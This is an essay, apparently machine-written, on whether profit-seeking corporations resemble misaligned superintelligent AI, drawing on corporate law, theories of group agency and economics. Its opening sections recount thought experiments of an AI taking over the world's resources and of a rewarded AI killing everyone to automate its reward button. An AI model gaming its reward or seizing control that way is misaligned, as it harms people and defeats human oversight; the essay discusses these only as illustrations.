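# Profit-Seeking Institutions as Misaligned Agents, and Whether the Pursuit of Capital Could End in Catastrophe

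## The claim that corporations already behave like dangerous AI

A corporation is a legal person, separate from its owners and staff, that can own property, make contracts and be sued. Most large businesses are corporations, and most of them exist to make money. Since about 2010, writers, including several science-fiction authors, have compared corporations to the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that some researchers fear: a system more capable than any person, which pursues a narrow goal and destroys whatever the goal leaves out.

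The comparison between corporations and machines is older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in the middle of the twentieth century. His book *The Human Use of Human Beings* describes armies, government bureaus, large laboratories and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He warned that people who hand their decisions to such machines, or to metal ones, will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions. He was thinking of the old stories in which someone gets exactly what he wished for and regrets it.

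### The terms of the comparison

The usual picture of a dangerous AI is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Tim O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023) retells it as the story of a factory AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible, takes over the world's resources to do so, and comes to treat people as an obstacle. No malice is involved, because the AI's goal includes nothing except paperclips. Similarly, a gardener told to get rid of the weeds, who cared about nothing else, might pave over the garden.

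The paperclip machine is an extreme case of an optimiser, a system that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high on some measure. An optimiser can work by planning, as a navigation app does when it compares routes and picks the quickest. It can also work by selection, which needs no plan. If the cafés on a street close when they lose money and open branches when they make money, the cafés there grow more profitable over the years, even if no owner thinks much about profit.

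Often the measure is only a proxy, which stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will get short calls, and some of its staff will hang up on difficult customers. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a post by Tim Maly on the blog Quiet Babylon, recounts a version of this problem involving an AI. People press a button whenever the machine answers correctly, so its goal becomes getting button presses, which is close to being helpful but not the same. Eventually it works out that the surest way to get presses is to kill everyone and automate the button.

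A side effect is a change that a system causes without aiming at it, because its goal gives that change no weight. For example, a navigation app that counts only travel time may send commuters down a quiet residential street at seven in the morning and disturb the residents' sleep. Economists have a related concept, the externality, which is a cost or benefit to others that is not reflected in any price the decision-maker pays or receives. When smoke from a wood stove drifts into the house next door, the price of the logs does not include the harm to the neighbour. The two concepts overlap but are not the same. A well-set tax on smoke would remove the externality, because the stove's owner would pay for the harm, but the smoke could still be a side effect, because the owner might still not care about the neighbour's health.

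Misalignment is a gap between the goal a system pursues and the interests of those it ought to serve. A corporation can serve its shareholders well and the public badly, so anyone who calls it misaligned has to specify whose interests they mean. The writers discussed here mostly mean the public's.

The gravest outcome in this vocabulary is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The depressions and world wars of the last century were terrible, but they don't meet this definition because humanity recovered from them.

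### From alien invasion to slow AI

Charles Stross, a British science-fiction novelist, started the modern argument in December 2010 with a short essay, "Invaders from Mars", which the blog post *Corperate Sociopathy and Utopia* (2010) reprints. He wanted to explain why voters feel powerless, with an answer he admitted was whimsical. He described corporations as "hive organisms" whose workers come and go, but put the collective's goals before their own while they belong. Those goals are growth, profitability and the avoidance of pain, which means lawsuits, prosecution or a fall in shareholder value. Corporations can in principle live for ever, though Stross put their average life at around 30 years. They have no national loyalty, so they move to where taxes and wages are low. His example was Ireland, whose government was then making brutal budget cuts but would not raise corporation tax for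 fear that the multinationals would leave. He concluded that humanity is living in the aftermath of an alien invasion, because corporations had used lobbying over trade treaties and pressure on lawmakers to produce a world "structured for the benefit of non-human entities with non-human goals".

That essay does not mention AI. Peter Frase introduced the comparison in a reply he posted the same day, *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* (2010). Frase liked the argument but thought Stross should have blamed capitalism rather than the corporation. In Karl Marx's account, capital is money used to buy and sell goods only to make more money. This process has no natural stopping point, and the capitalist merely carries it out. Since people made this "alien" power themselves, Frase added, the right science-fiction parallel is a robot takeover.

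The economist Paul Krugman objected from the opposite side, in a *New York Times* piece that Futurismic, a science-fiction webzine, quoted that month. He saw greedy individuals in the financial crisis of 2008, not hive minds. These people, he argued, used the corporate form to enrich themselves and often wrecked the corporation while doing it, as at Lehman Brothers and AIG.

By 2017 Stross was comparing corporations to machines rather than aliens. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave that December to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, he called corporations "very old, very slow" AI and dated their arrival to some time between 1553 and 1844. (In 1844 the British Parliament began to let people register a company for a fee. Founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.) He argued that corporations are legal persons that have goals and act on them, and that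 the people in them can be replaced, much like the cells of a body, including a chief executive who damages the firm.

Stross then took up Elon Musk's fear of the paperclip maximiser and applied it to Musk's own companies, with Tesla maximising batteries and SpaceX maximising payloads in orbit. Beneath these overt goals, every company has an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. A company usually earns revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it tries to change its environment so that money comes in regardless.

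Stross's main example was the car industry. Mass motoring needs fuel, roads, insurance and favourable laws, and carmakers pay lobbyists to get those laws. Stross called this cluster of industries a "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem" and said that it kills about 1.25 million people a year, the World Health Organization's figure for road deaths, as a side effect of the drive to sell new cars. Not all of those deaths can be attributed to that drive, since people want to travel fast for their own reasons and a state-run car industry would also have road deaths. Stross also acknowledged that cars now have seat belts and crumple zones because governments required them. Societies use regulation to restrain such maximisers, but he thought it fails when regulators come from the industries they oversee and keep serving them, or when the law arrives too late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices,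 for example, took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their visitors.

Retellings of the talk often omit two points. Stross conceded that real corporations, unlike the paperclip machine, have several goals at once. They pursue their stated purpose as well as profit, expansion into new markets, and the wishes of whoever is in charge. He also didn't mean the comparison to reassure people about computers. Although he dismissed predictions of self-improving superintelligence as religion in disguise, he expected the law to cope even worse with fast software than it had with slow companies.

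Ted Chiang, also a science-fiction writer, applied the comparison to the people warning about AI in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News from the same month. He began with another of Musk's examples, an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends civilisation in order to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. He had once found it odd that such an intelligent machine would never consider whether its plan was a good idea, an ability psychologists call insight. Then he realised that corporations are machines without insight, and that they are everywhere. The people who run them presumably have insight, he argued, but capitalism does not reward them for using it and teaches them to let the market decide what "good" means. Chiang saw the same character in the strawberry machine and in a start-up that wants exponential growth, the ruin of its competitors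 and no outside control. He concluded that technologists had unconsciously made "a devil in their own image". He thought their fears were sincere but denied that this made the threat real. He worried instead about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded in January 2018 with a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations resemble superintelligent AI and extended the comparison to other optimisers. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money, and politics for electability. Corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers, he argued, so one should expect them to resemble each other in some ways. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence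 might likewise understand human values and be indifferent to them.

Alexander argued that a resemblance between corporations and dangerous AI does not show that AI is safe. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he pointed out, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He rejected the claim that people who fear AI are projecting their own faults, because a search for resemblances always succeeds. By the same reasoning, one could say that physicists came up with black holes by projecting the way star physicists absorb university funding. Alexander also said Chiang had the history wrong, since the worry began with Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and reached the technology billionaires later.

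Alexander is plainly right about the inference, since a fear can mirror the person who holds it and still be correct. Some of his commenters objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and never set out to prove AI harmless. That is true of most of the essay, but in one passage Chiang says that the fears reflect the technologists' character and not a real threat. Chiang does make one argument about AI itself, which is that "superintelligence" is too vague a notion to give anyone a reason to expect a ruthless machine rather than a benevolent genie or a harmless mathematician. Alexander's post does not answer that argument, and he refers readers elsewhere for the positive case that AI is dangerous.

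The comparison has since become milder. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, starts from Chiang's later remark that most fears about AI are at bottom fears about capitalism. The essay argues that people confuse two sets of problems, those of the technology and those of capitalism. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or it could let the practice's managers assign her five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. Market incentives determine which of these happens, whereas a model that mixes up its facts has a technological fault.

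### Three claims that often run together

Much of the disagreement so far comes from writers who switched between claims without saying so. Each claim could be true while the others are false.

The narrowest version of the claim is that a single corporation, such as Tesla or Facebook, is an agent whose goal departs from the public's interests. Stross's remarks about Musk's companies are one example, and O'Reilly's charge that people have already built "a race of paperclip maximizers" by commanding companies to raise profits and shareholder value is another. This version holds only if a corporation is in some real sense an agent and actually pursues profit. Krugman's account of looters is a difficulty for both conditions, because in it individuals used the company as a tool for their own goals.

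A second claim is about the competitive economy as a whole, and it doesn't require any firm to be monstrous, or even to be an agent. If competition removes businesses that sacrifice profit for something else, the economy drifts towards whatever is profitable, as the cafés do, regardless of what the people in it would prefer. Frase takes this view in replying to Stross, whose ecosystem of carmakers, oil companies and road builders comes close to it. Chiang moves from the first claim to the second within a paragraph, starting with corporations that lack insight and ending with capitalism eroding the insight of the people who run them. The difference matters in practice. If the fault lies in competition, kinder chief executives would change little, because they would face the same rivals.

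The claim can also apply to institutions that seek political power. Wiener included armies and bureaus on his list, and Alexander counted politics among the optimisers. One commenter under Alexander's post said that singling out corporations takes a good deal of motivated reasoning. Another thought that goals diverge from values under every economic system, and probably more so where the state uses force more freely. Stross, by contrast, mostly treated governments as captured or reshaped by corporations. If parties, ministries and armies have the same fault independently of corporate influence, then moving an industry from private owners to the state would not fix it.

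### What people conclude from the likeness

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared the abilities of corporations with those of superintelligent software to test how good the analogy is. He began by observing that people who accept the analogy then disagree with one another, mostly along political lines.

Some conclude that corporations are the real threat, and that societies should control them much more tightly or abolish them. This view can quickly become a reason to ignore AI. For example, *Four short links* (2018), a reading list from the technology publisher O'Reilly, summarized Stross's talk by telling readers not to worry about AI because corporations were already the runaway artificial entity. But Stross had spent part of the talk warning about new uses of AI, beginning with targeted political propaganda.

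Others find the comparison reassuring. They say corporations have helped make humanity vastly richer over the past two centuries, with comparatively minor side effects, so if corporations are misaligned superintelligences, AI should turn out no worse. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has since developed a similar argument.

The remaining group holds that societies have learned to control corporations well enough to get useful work out of them without disaster, and that their methods may be useful for AI. O'Reilly looked for lessons in the cases where control failed. Boards and executives are supposed to restrain the company, but they hold stock options, so they profit from what they are supposed to check. He wanted AI developers to build several competing goals into their systems from the start, and governments to require registration and regular audits, much as they do with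 companies. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, cites a *Harvard Business Review* article that likens AI alignment to the central problem of corporate governance. Lawyers and economists call a general form of this the principal–agent problem, which is how to get someone who acts for you, and knows more than you do, to serve your interests.

These conclusions depend to different degrees on the likeness between corporations and AI. The case for reining in corporations could stand even if computers did not exist. The comforting view holds only if future machines are no more dangerous than companies. Borrowing from corporate governance requires that controls designed for organisations made of people also work on software.

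## Whether a corporation is an agent

Calling a single corporation such as Tesla or Facebook misaligned assumes that it can have a goal, which would make it an agent of some kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent very broadly as a being with the capacity to act. Both sides of the dispute over corporate agency could accept this definition and still disagree about whether the corporation itself acts or only the people in it do, so settling the dispute requires a stricter test.

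### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), first set out what any agent needs and then argued that some groups have it. An agent needs states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires or preferences), and the capacity to process both and act on them. A state counts as one of these because of the job it does, so it need not be in a brain. One of List and Pettit's examples is a small robot that scans a table for fallen cylinders and sets them upright. It registers which cylinders are down, tends to set them upright, and can move them.

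A brewery seems to qualify as an agent too. Its accounts and sales forecasts represent the world, its budget and targets supply its goals, and its staff act on both. That would make it a group agent, an organisation with its own beliefs and goals that acts on them in a way not reducible to any one member's. List and Pettit's main argument is against the obvious objection that the brewery has no beliefs beyond those of its directors, so that "the brewery expects a hot summer" is just short for "most of the directors expect a hot summer".

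### Three directors and a safety device

Suppose the three directors of a furniture factory must decide whether to fit a new safety device to the saws. They agree that the company should fit it if and only if the danger is serious and the device works, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Should the company fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
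| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director reasons correctly, yet the board finds by two votes to one that the danger is serious, by two to one that the device works, and by two to one that the company should not fit it. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The conflict can be sharper with a third condition, such as that the company can afford the device. If each director rejects a different condition, all three conditions pass by two votes to one, but the directors unanimously reject the device.

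List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure, majority or otherwise, can meet four reasonable demands at once when questions are logically connected like this. The procedure would have to work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, give every member equal weight, settle each question by the same rule and only from the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

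A company can't leave this contradiction standing for long, because other people rely on its statements. If its managers have told the insurer that the saws are dangerous and told the staff that the device works, a lawyer for the next injured worker will ask why they never fitted it. Every consistent set of answers includes at least one that a majority of the board rejects, so the board has to overrule one of its majorities. It can vote on the two factual questions and let the agreed rule settle the rest, in which case the company fits the device although Ben and Carla think it should not. Or it can stand by its vote against the device and put on record that the danger is slight or that the device is useless, although a majority rejects each of these claims.

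Real boards may not notice this, since the questions can come up months apart. The directors might find in January that the saws are dangerous and in March that the device works. By June, those votes would have decided whether to buy the device, whatever most of the directors then thought about buying it.

The argument establishes that nobody can infer a company's view on a question from its directors' views on that question. It doesn't follow that anything exists besides the directors and their procedure, since anyone with the whole table and the voting rule can work out what the company will conclude. Nor is the argument evidence that a company is conscious or feels anything. If the company has a "mind", it has one only in the thin sense that the cylinder robot does. In a company where the founder decides everything, the dilemma never comes up, because the company's view is the founder's,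 and one person's views are usually consistent enough to act on.

Directors can also manipulate the procedure. If Ben knows that the votes on the facts will decide the outcome, he can vote that the danger is slight even though he believes otherwise. The board then finds, by two votes to one, that the danger is slight, and the company buys no device, as he wished. Knowing what each director wants helps more in predicting such a board than knowing what "the company" believes. This seriously limits List and Pettit's argument, but Ben's vote also has consequences he doesn't control. The minutes now record that the saws are safe, and a safety manager who never met Ben may cancel the training course because of this.

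### The firm as a nexus of contracts

Economists have a well-known reason for denying that corporations have aims at all. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described most organisations as legal fictions, constructs that let the law treat an organisation as if it were an individual. They saw the firm as only a "nexus" of contracts with workers, suppliers, lenders, shareholders and customers. These people have conflicting objectives, and the firm's behaviour is the balance they reach. "The firm is not an individual," they wrote, and its behaviour is like that of a market. They argued that people rarely imagine the wheat market has intentions, but often make that mistake about organisations. They therefore thought it seriously misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be, or whether it has a social responsibility.

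People were debating that last question at the time. Gindis argues in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* that Jensen and Meckling framed the definition in response to American society and politics in the early and mid-1970s. The definition has remained influential. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) quotes a description of the agency theory of the firm, which grew out of the 1976 article, as "the dominant theory of modern corporate law".

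The article supports the denial less than its fame suggests. Jensen and Meckling conceded that their definition has little substantive content. They meant it to direct attention to why people make these contracts and what follows from them. They also asserted the firm's likeness to a market more than they argued for it. Gindis (2009) objects that such theories either deny that the firm exists or reduce it to its parts.

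The idea of a firm as a nexus of contracts is also awkward, because a contract needs parties. Jensen and Meckling themselves describe contracts between "the legal fiction (the firm)" and the people who supply it or buy from it. The wheat market, by contrast, is not a party to any contract. If a carmaker agrees to buy steel for ten years, it still has to pay even if every manager involved has left by the fifth. But this shows only that the corporation is a lasting legal person, which is not enough for agency. A shell company in Jersey with no staff can own a yacht, but nobody would say it has opinions.

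List and Pettit's answer is better because it rests on how a company forms its views. They can accept that contracts hold a company together and still ask what the company does as a whole. Buyers and sellers in a wheat market need to agree only on a price, and nobody has to make Tuesday's trades consistent with Monday's. A board, however, has to reconcile its decisions with one another. The dilemma shows that adding up the directors' opinions may not give the board a coherent view to act on, so it needs a procedure for forming a view as a company, and that view can differ from what most of its members think. Jensen and Meckling leave out this step when they describe a company's behavior as a balance of individual objectives.

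### Krugman's looters

Krugman replied to Stross that greedy individuals use the corporate form for their own ends. This objection is harder to answer because it concerns what happens inside real companies. In the passage Futurismic quoted, he wrote that the man in the grey flannel suit, the loyal company man of the 1950s, had given way to the man in a very expensive Armani suit. He thought the worst offenders in politics were also identifiable people with large personal fortunes, such as the Koch brothers.

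Jensen and Meckling describe a mechanism for this. A manager who owns the whole firm pays the full dollar for every dollar he spends on thick carpets or on contracts for his friends. If he sells 95 per cent of the shares and stays on as manager, the same dollar costs him five cents, and the other owners pay the rest. Unless they watch him closely, he will spend more. On this account, a company's apparent goal may be only the wishes of whoever can spend its money.

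List and Pettit's theory can accommodate such people. In their account, an organisation must be designed so that its members have their own reasons to play their part, and one that isn't will be a poor agent or not an agent at all. That concedes a good deal to Krugman. If Lehman's executives ran the bank for themselves, it makes little sense to explain its collapse by its goals.

Readers who argued about this under Futurismic's post partly settled it. One compared a corporation to a car, whose parts work together but which goes where the driver takes it. Another thought the looters had gained their power partly from the corporate form, because people inside the company would not challenge them. The car comparison suggests checking whether the conduct depends on who is in charge. A car stops when the driver gets out, but a bank whose chief executive resigns on Friday will still be lending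 under the same credit rules on Monday. If a new chief executive would have done much the same thing, it is reasonable to look to the company for the explanation, but Krugman is right to look to the person if the conduct stopped when that person left.

### Predicting a company as if it had a mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't depend on how a thing works inside. Taking the intentional stance towards something means assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, then seeing whether this predicts its behaviour. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking what a good player who wanted to win would do than by tracing the program's circuits. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

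Companies do fairly well on this test. When a government announces a tax on sugary drinks, one can guess that the makers will lobby against it and then put less sugar in the drinks, even without knowing who works for them. More detailed predictions are less reliable. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that the people in a company don't always pursue the same goals. An executive may pass up a gain for the firm because she fears being prosecuted herself. A person can also often see a better way to reach what the entry calls a corporation's "pseudo-goals" than the one the corporation is following. But the entry adds that humans don't have perfectly consistent goals either, so inconsistency alone can't disqualify a company.

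A more basic problem with the intentional stance is that too many things qualify as agents under it. Even a thermostat qualifies, because one can predict its behavior by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter definition, intended to help researchers tell which parts of an AI system are pursuing goals. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world in a different way. The paper's counterexample is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, since the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive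 to price.

"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left its chance is 0.30. If the experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap. Given time to learn this, the mouse starts going left, and that change in behavior is the evidence that it is an agent.

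The same method separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was, which shows that position mattered only as a means. One could in principle test a chain of shops this way, by having a government pay it a fixed sum each year regardless of its sales. If the managers still adjusted prices to raise sales, then sales would be one of the chain's goals and not just a means to profit.

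Kenton and colleagues also show that whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. An installed thermostat fails their test because it would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that made it does count as an agent. Much of a large company is like the thermostat. A claims desk at an insurance firm might apply the same formula for years, even after the formula has begun to lose money. The desk alone fails the test, but the firm passes because its managers eventually revise the formula.

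This test can't refute Jensen and Meckling by itself, because the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out a real decision, the procedure labels that decision's effects as decisions instead. A model that includes a company's prices but not the managers who set them will therefore show the prices as the company's own decision, even if the company is nothing but its managers. The procedure also treats separate agents as one when they share a goal, as Kenton and colleagues found with a robot helping a human. They regard this as an error to correct, but it is instructive for companies, since a board whose members all wanted the same thing would appear as a single agent, while Krugman's looters, each with a private goal, would appear as several.

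### A corporation, a stock market, a crowd and a state

| | List and Pettit's conditions | Intentional stance | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Passes if it has a working way of forming and keeping to a view | Predicts the broad moves, misses much of the detail | Passes when modelled as a unit |
| Stock market | Fails for want of a goal | Adds little to knowing what traders want | Fails once the model includes the traders |
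| Crowd | Fails | Helps only while the people share a purpose | Fails in most cases |
| State | Passes if its institutions work together | Predicts the broad moves, misses much of the detail | Passes when modelled as a unit |

Of the four, the stock market is the easiest to mistake for an agent. Share prices contain a lot of information, and Arbital observes that they often reflect better judgment than the companies' own, since a share price often falls after a company does something stupid. So a market has something close to beliefs. But it has no goal, because each trader is trying to make money and prices don't adjust to bring about any further result. If share prices stopped affecting anything except traders' own gains, including how easily companies could raise money, they would still move with the news about earnings. A company that learned that the prices it charges no longer affected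 its sales or income would have no reason to keep adjusting them. An economy made up of markets may still move steadily in one direction, as the street of cafés did, without any agent steering it.

People leaving a stadium jam the nearest exit, though none of them wants a jam. Each looks for his own way out, and the crowd as a whole has no policy to change. A crowd marching on a parliament is closer to being an agent, because for an afternoon we can predict where it will go from its purpose. But it has no way to settle on a view when its members disagree, and no one has the authority to speak for it. If the marchers elect a committee and agree on a programme, they have begun to become a group agent.

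States also have arrangements for pursuing goals. A central bank raises interest rates to slow inflation, and it would presumably cut them if it learned that higher rates made inflation worse. List and Pettit count governments as group agents, along with companies, trade unions, churches and universities. Jensen and Meckling class cities, states and the US federal government as legal fictions, as they do private firms. Both accounts therefore put companies and governments in the same category. Anyone who holds that companies don't want anything, because they are only sets of arrangements among individuals, has to say the same of states.

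Only some corporations are agents. A shell company is not one, and a firm controlled by its founder pursues the founder's goals rather than its own. The best candidates are large, old companies with written policies, turnover among managers, and a board that has to answer for its earlier decisions. These companies are agents in more than a figurative sense, although they are often less single-minded than the people who work for them.

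## Whether firms maximise profit

A company can be an agent without seeking profit. Universities and trade unions also meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency, and neither exists to make a profit. People who call corporations profit maximisers usually argue that the law requires them to maximise profit, that competition removes firms that do anything else, or that owners reward and threaten managers until they comply. All three push firms towards profit, but much less strongly than the comparison with a paperclip maximiser suggests.

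### What the law requires

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the best-known defence of profit as a company's proper aim, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If he spends more on cutting pollution than the law or the company's interest demands, he is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected him. Friedman was telling executives what they ought to do, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already compelled them to do it. His rule also allows for owners who want something other than profit. If people set up a corporation to run a hospital, he wrote, its manager's objective is to provide the service.

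Lawyers who think American law does require profit often cite a Michigan case, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). In 1916 Henry Ford cut the price of his company's cars from $440 to $360, although it could have sold more than 600,000 a year at the higher price. The cut gave up at least $48 million. He also kept the company's profits to pay for expansion, including an iron smelter, instead of declaring special dividends. He said he wanted to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. The Dodge brothers, who were minority shareholders, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not replace it with another. It ordered a dividend of about $19.3 million, but it let the expansion go ahead and left prices and wages to the directors, explaining that judges "are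 not business experts".

*The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy* (Rhee, 2023) calls it mythmaking to cite the case as proof that American corporate law has always put shareholders first. Ford's motives are also in doubt. *Dodge v. Ford: What Happened and Why?* argues that he was protecting a very profitable monopoly. On this account, he needed cash for the new factory, and high wages motivated the workers and kept union organisers out, but he could not say this in court without damaging the brand among workers and car buyers. If that is right, the most famous case of a businessman sacrificing profit for the public was mostly good business, and executives' stated goals are poor evidence of what their companies pursue.

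Delaware's courts matter more today, because most large American companies are incorporated there. Their clearest statement on profit came in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a dispute over the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The site charged only for some job adverts and for rental listings by New York brokers. eBay owned 28.4 per cent of the company and had started a rival site. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled Craigslist, responded with several measures, including a "poison pill", which lets the other shareholders buy new shares for almost nothing if anyone acquires too large a stake. They said the pill would protect the site's public-service mission after they died.

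The judge struck the pill down. He admired their wish to serve communities, but they had chosen to form a for-profit corporation and had taken eBay's money. The corporation's directors therefore had to promote its value for stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He also cancelled an issue of new shares but upheld a change to board elections that stopped eBay from choosing a director on its own, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. Craigslist did not have to start charging for its free adverts.

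Such cases seldom go further, mainly because of the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest, and the person suing has to show otherwise. Suppose a shareholder complains that a supermarket pays its cashiers two dollars an hour more than its rivals do, and the directors reply that better-paid staff stay longer and steal less. The court will not check whether the savings cover the higher wages. The judge in the Craigslist case took the same view of decisions about higher wages, charitable gifts and company culture. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because courts scrutinise a poison pill more closely, and partly because they made no serious attempt to show that their policy would ever be profitable.

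Texas wrote the business judgement rule into statute in 2025 to shield directors from "frivolous suits" (Texas Legislature, *Bill Analysis*, 2025). Delaware lets a company's charter waive directors' liability even for gross negligence, as Jackson (2026) explains in *Fewer shareholder rights means we need more fiduciary duties*. Courts are stricter about loyalty. In 2026 a Delaware judge barred the internet company Cloudflare from restructuring its shares to preserve its founders' control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that a board committee acted to appease the founders. Directors are therefore fairly safe if they forgo profit through bad judgement, but not if they help themselves or their friends.

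Delaware law does, however, require directors to pursue long-term value for their own company's shareholders. In Laster (2024), *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the whole economy. He reasoned that most shareholders own shares in many companies, so they lose if Meta profits by harming other businesses. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the claim because directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that one company. This duty is the standard of conduct, which is what directors are supposed to do. Courts judge directors afterwards by a separate standard of review, which is usually so lenient that directors can fall far short of the standard of conduct without losing a case.

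Owners can also choose a goal other than profit. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014), family-owned companies objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives in their staff health insurance. The government argued that profit-making companies could not exercise religion. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that corporate law does not require such companies "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else", and that many don't. They may, for instance, spend more on pollution control than the law demands, "so long as its owners agree". People who quote the decision against shareholder primacy tend to leave out that condition. Friedman could have accepted the decision, because it lets owners choose other goals while managers still answer to them.

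Lawyers still disagree about how much freedom directors have. *Corporate Power Is Corporate Purpose II*, by Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, quotes the legal scholars Johnson and Millon, who say that the law gives companies "broad discretion" to temper profit with other values. Strine shares their view of what the law should be but denies that it is the law now. Even on his stricter reading, it is mostly wrong to say that companies are legally bound to maximise profit. Directors in Delaware must aim at shareholder value unless the charter provides otherwise, but no court will punish them for failing to find the most profitable price or plan.

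### Takeovers, pay and investors

Shareholders have quicker ways to discipline directors than suing them. Friedman expected them to fire an executive who spent their money on good causes. If they didn't, he expected the share price to fall and new shareholders to buy the company. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and its managers keep an old factory open out of loyalty to a town. If the company would be worth $130 million with the factory closed, a buyer can offer $115 million, close it and keep the difference. But if closing the factory would add only $3 million, the lawyers and the premium over the market price would probably cost more than the buyer could gain. Managers can therefore sacrifice a little profit, but sacrificing a lot puts them at risk of a takeover.

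Milder pressures start much earlier. Berger, a lawyer, writes that directors who put other groups ahead of shareholders may have their ideas rejected in the boardroom, face scorn in the business press and lose their seats. Pay also encourages directors to favour shareholders. The complaint against Meta described rules requiring each outside director to own at least $750,000 of its shares and each employee director to own at least $4 million. Someone with that much invested in a single company has a reason to care about its share price, whatever their legal duties.

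These pressures can fail at very large companies. Mark Zuckerberg owned only 13.6 per cent of Meta's equity, according to the same complaint, but his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority. Nobody can take the company over or vote him out against his will. His stake was worth about $67.6 billion, so he had a large personal interest in Meta's profits. If he came to care more about something other than profit, the other shareholders could do little except sell.

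### Competition and the survival of the profitable

Competition might produce profit-seeking firms even if no manager wanted profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed an economics that "dispenses with 'profit maximization'" as an assumption about what people do. He thought the future was too uncertain for anyone to know which action would earn the most. Firms try different things, and competition determines which firms survive, much as natural selection does with organisms.

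Alchian illustrated this with drivers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. After a day, everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might conclude that they had planned the trip well. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will shift there because different drivers have fuel, even though nobody has changed route. None of these drivers would pass the causal test of agency. A whole industry can respond to a change in costs in the same way.

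The argument is much weaker than people often suppose. Alchian wrote, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success", in a passage that the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) quotes. A firm can therefore survive without making as much profit as possible. Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, that a firm will prosper and expand if its behaviour, whatever determines it, happens to match "rational and informed maximization of returns", and will otherwise lose resources. *Special Issue Introduction: Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* contrasts Alchian, who expected only that the better firms would outlast the worse ones, with Friedman, who expected optimisation.

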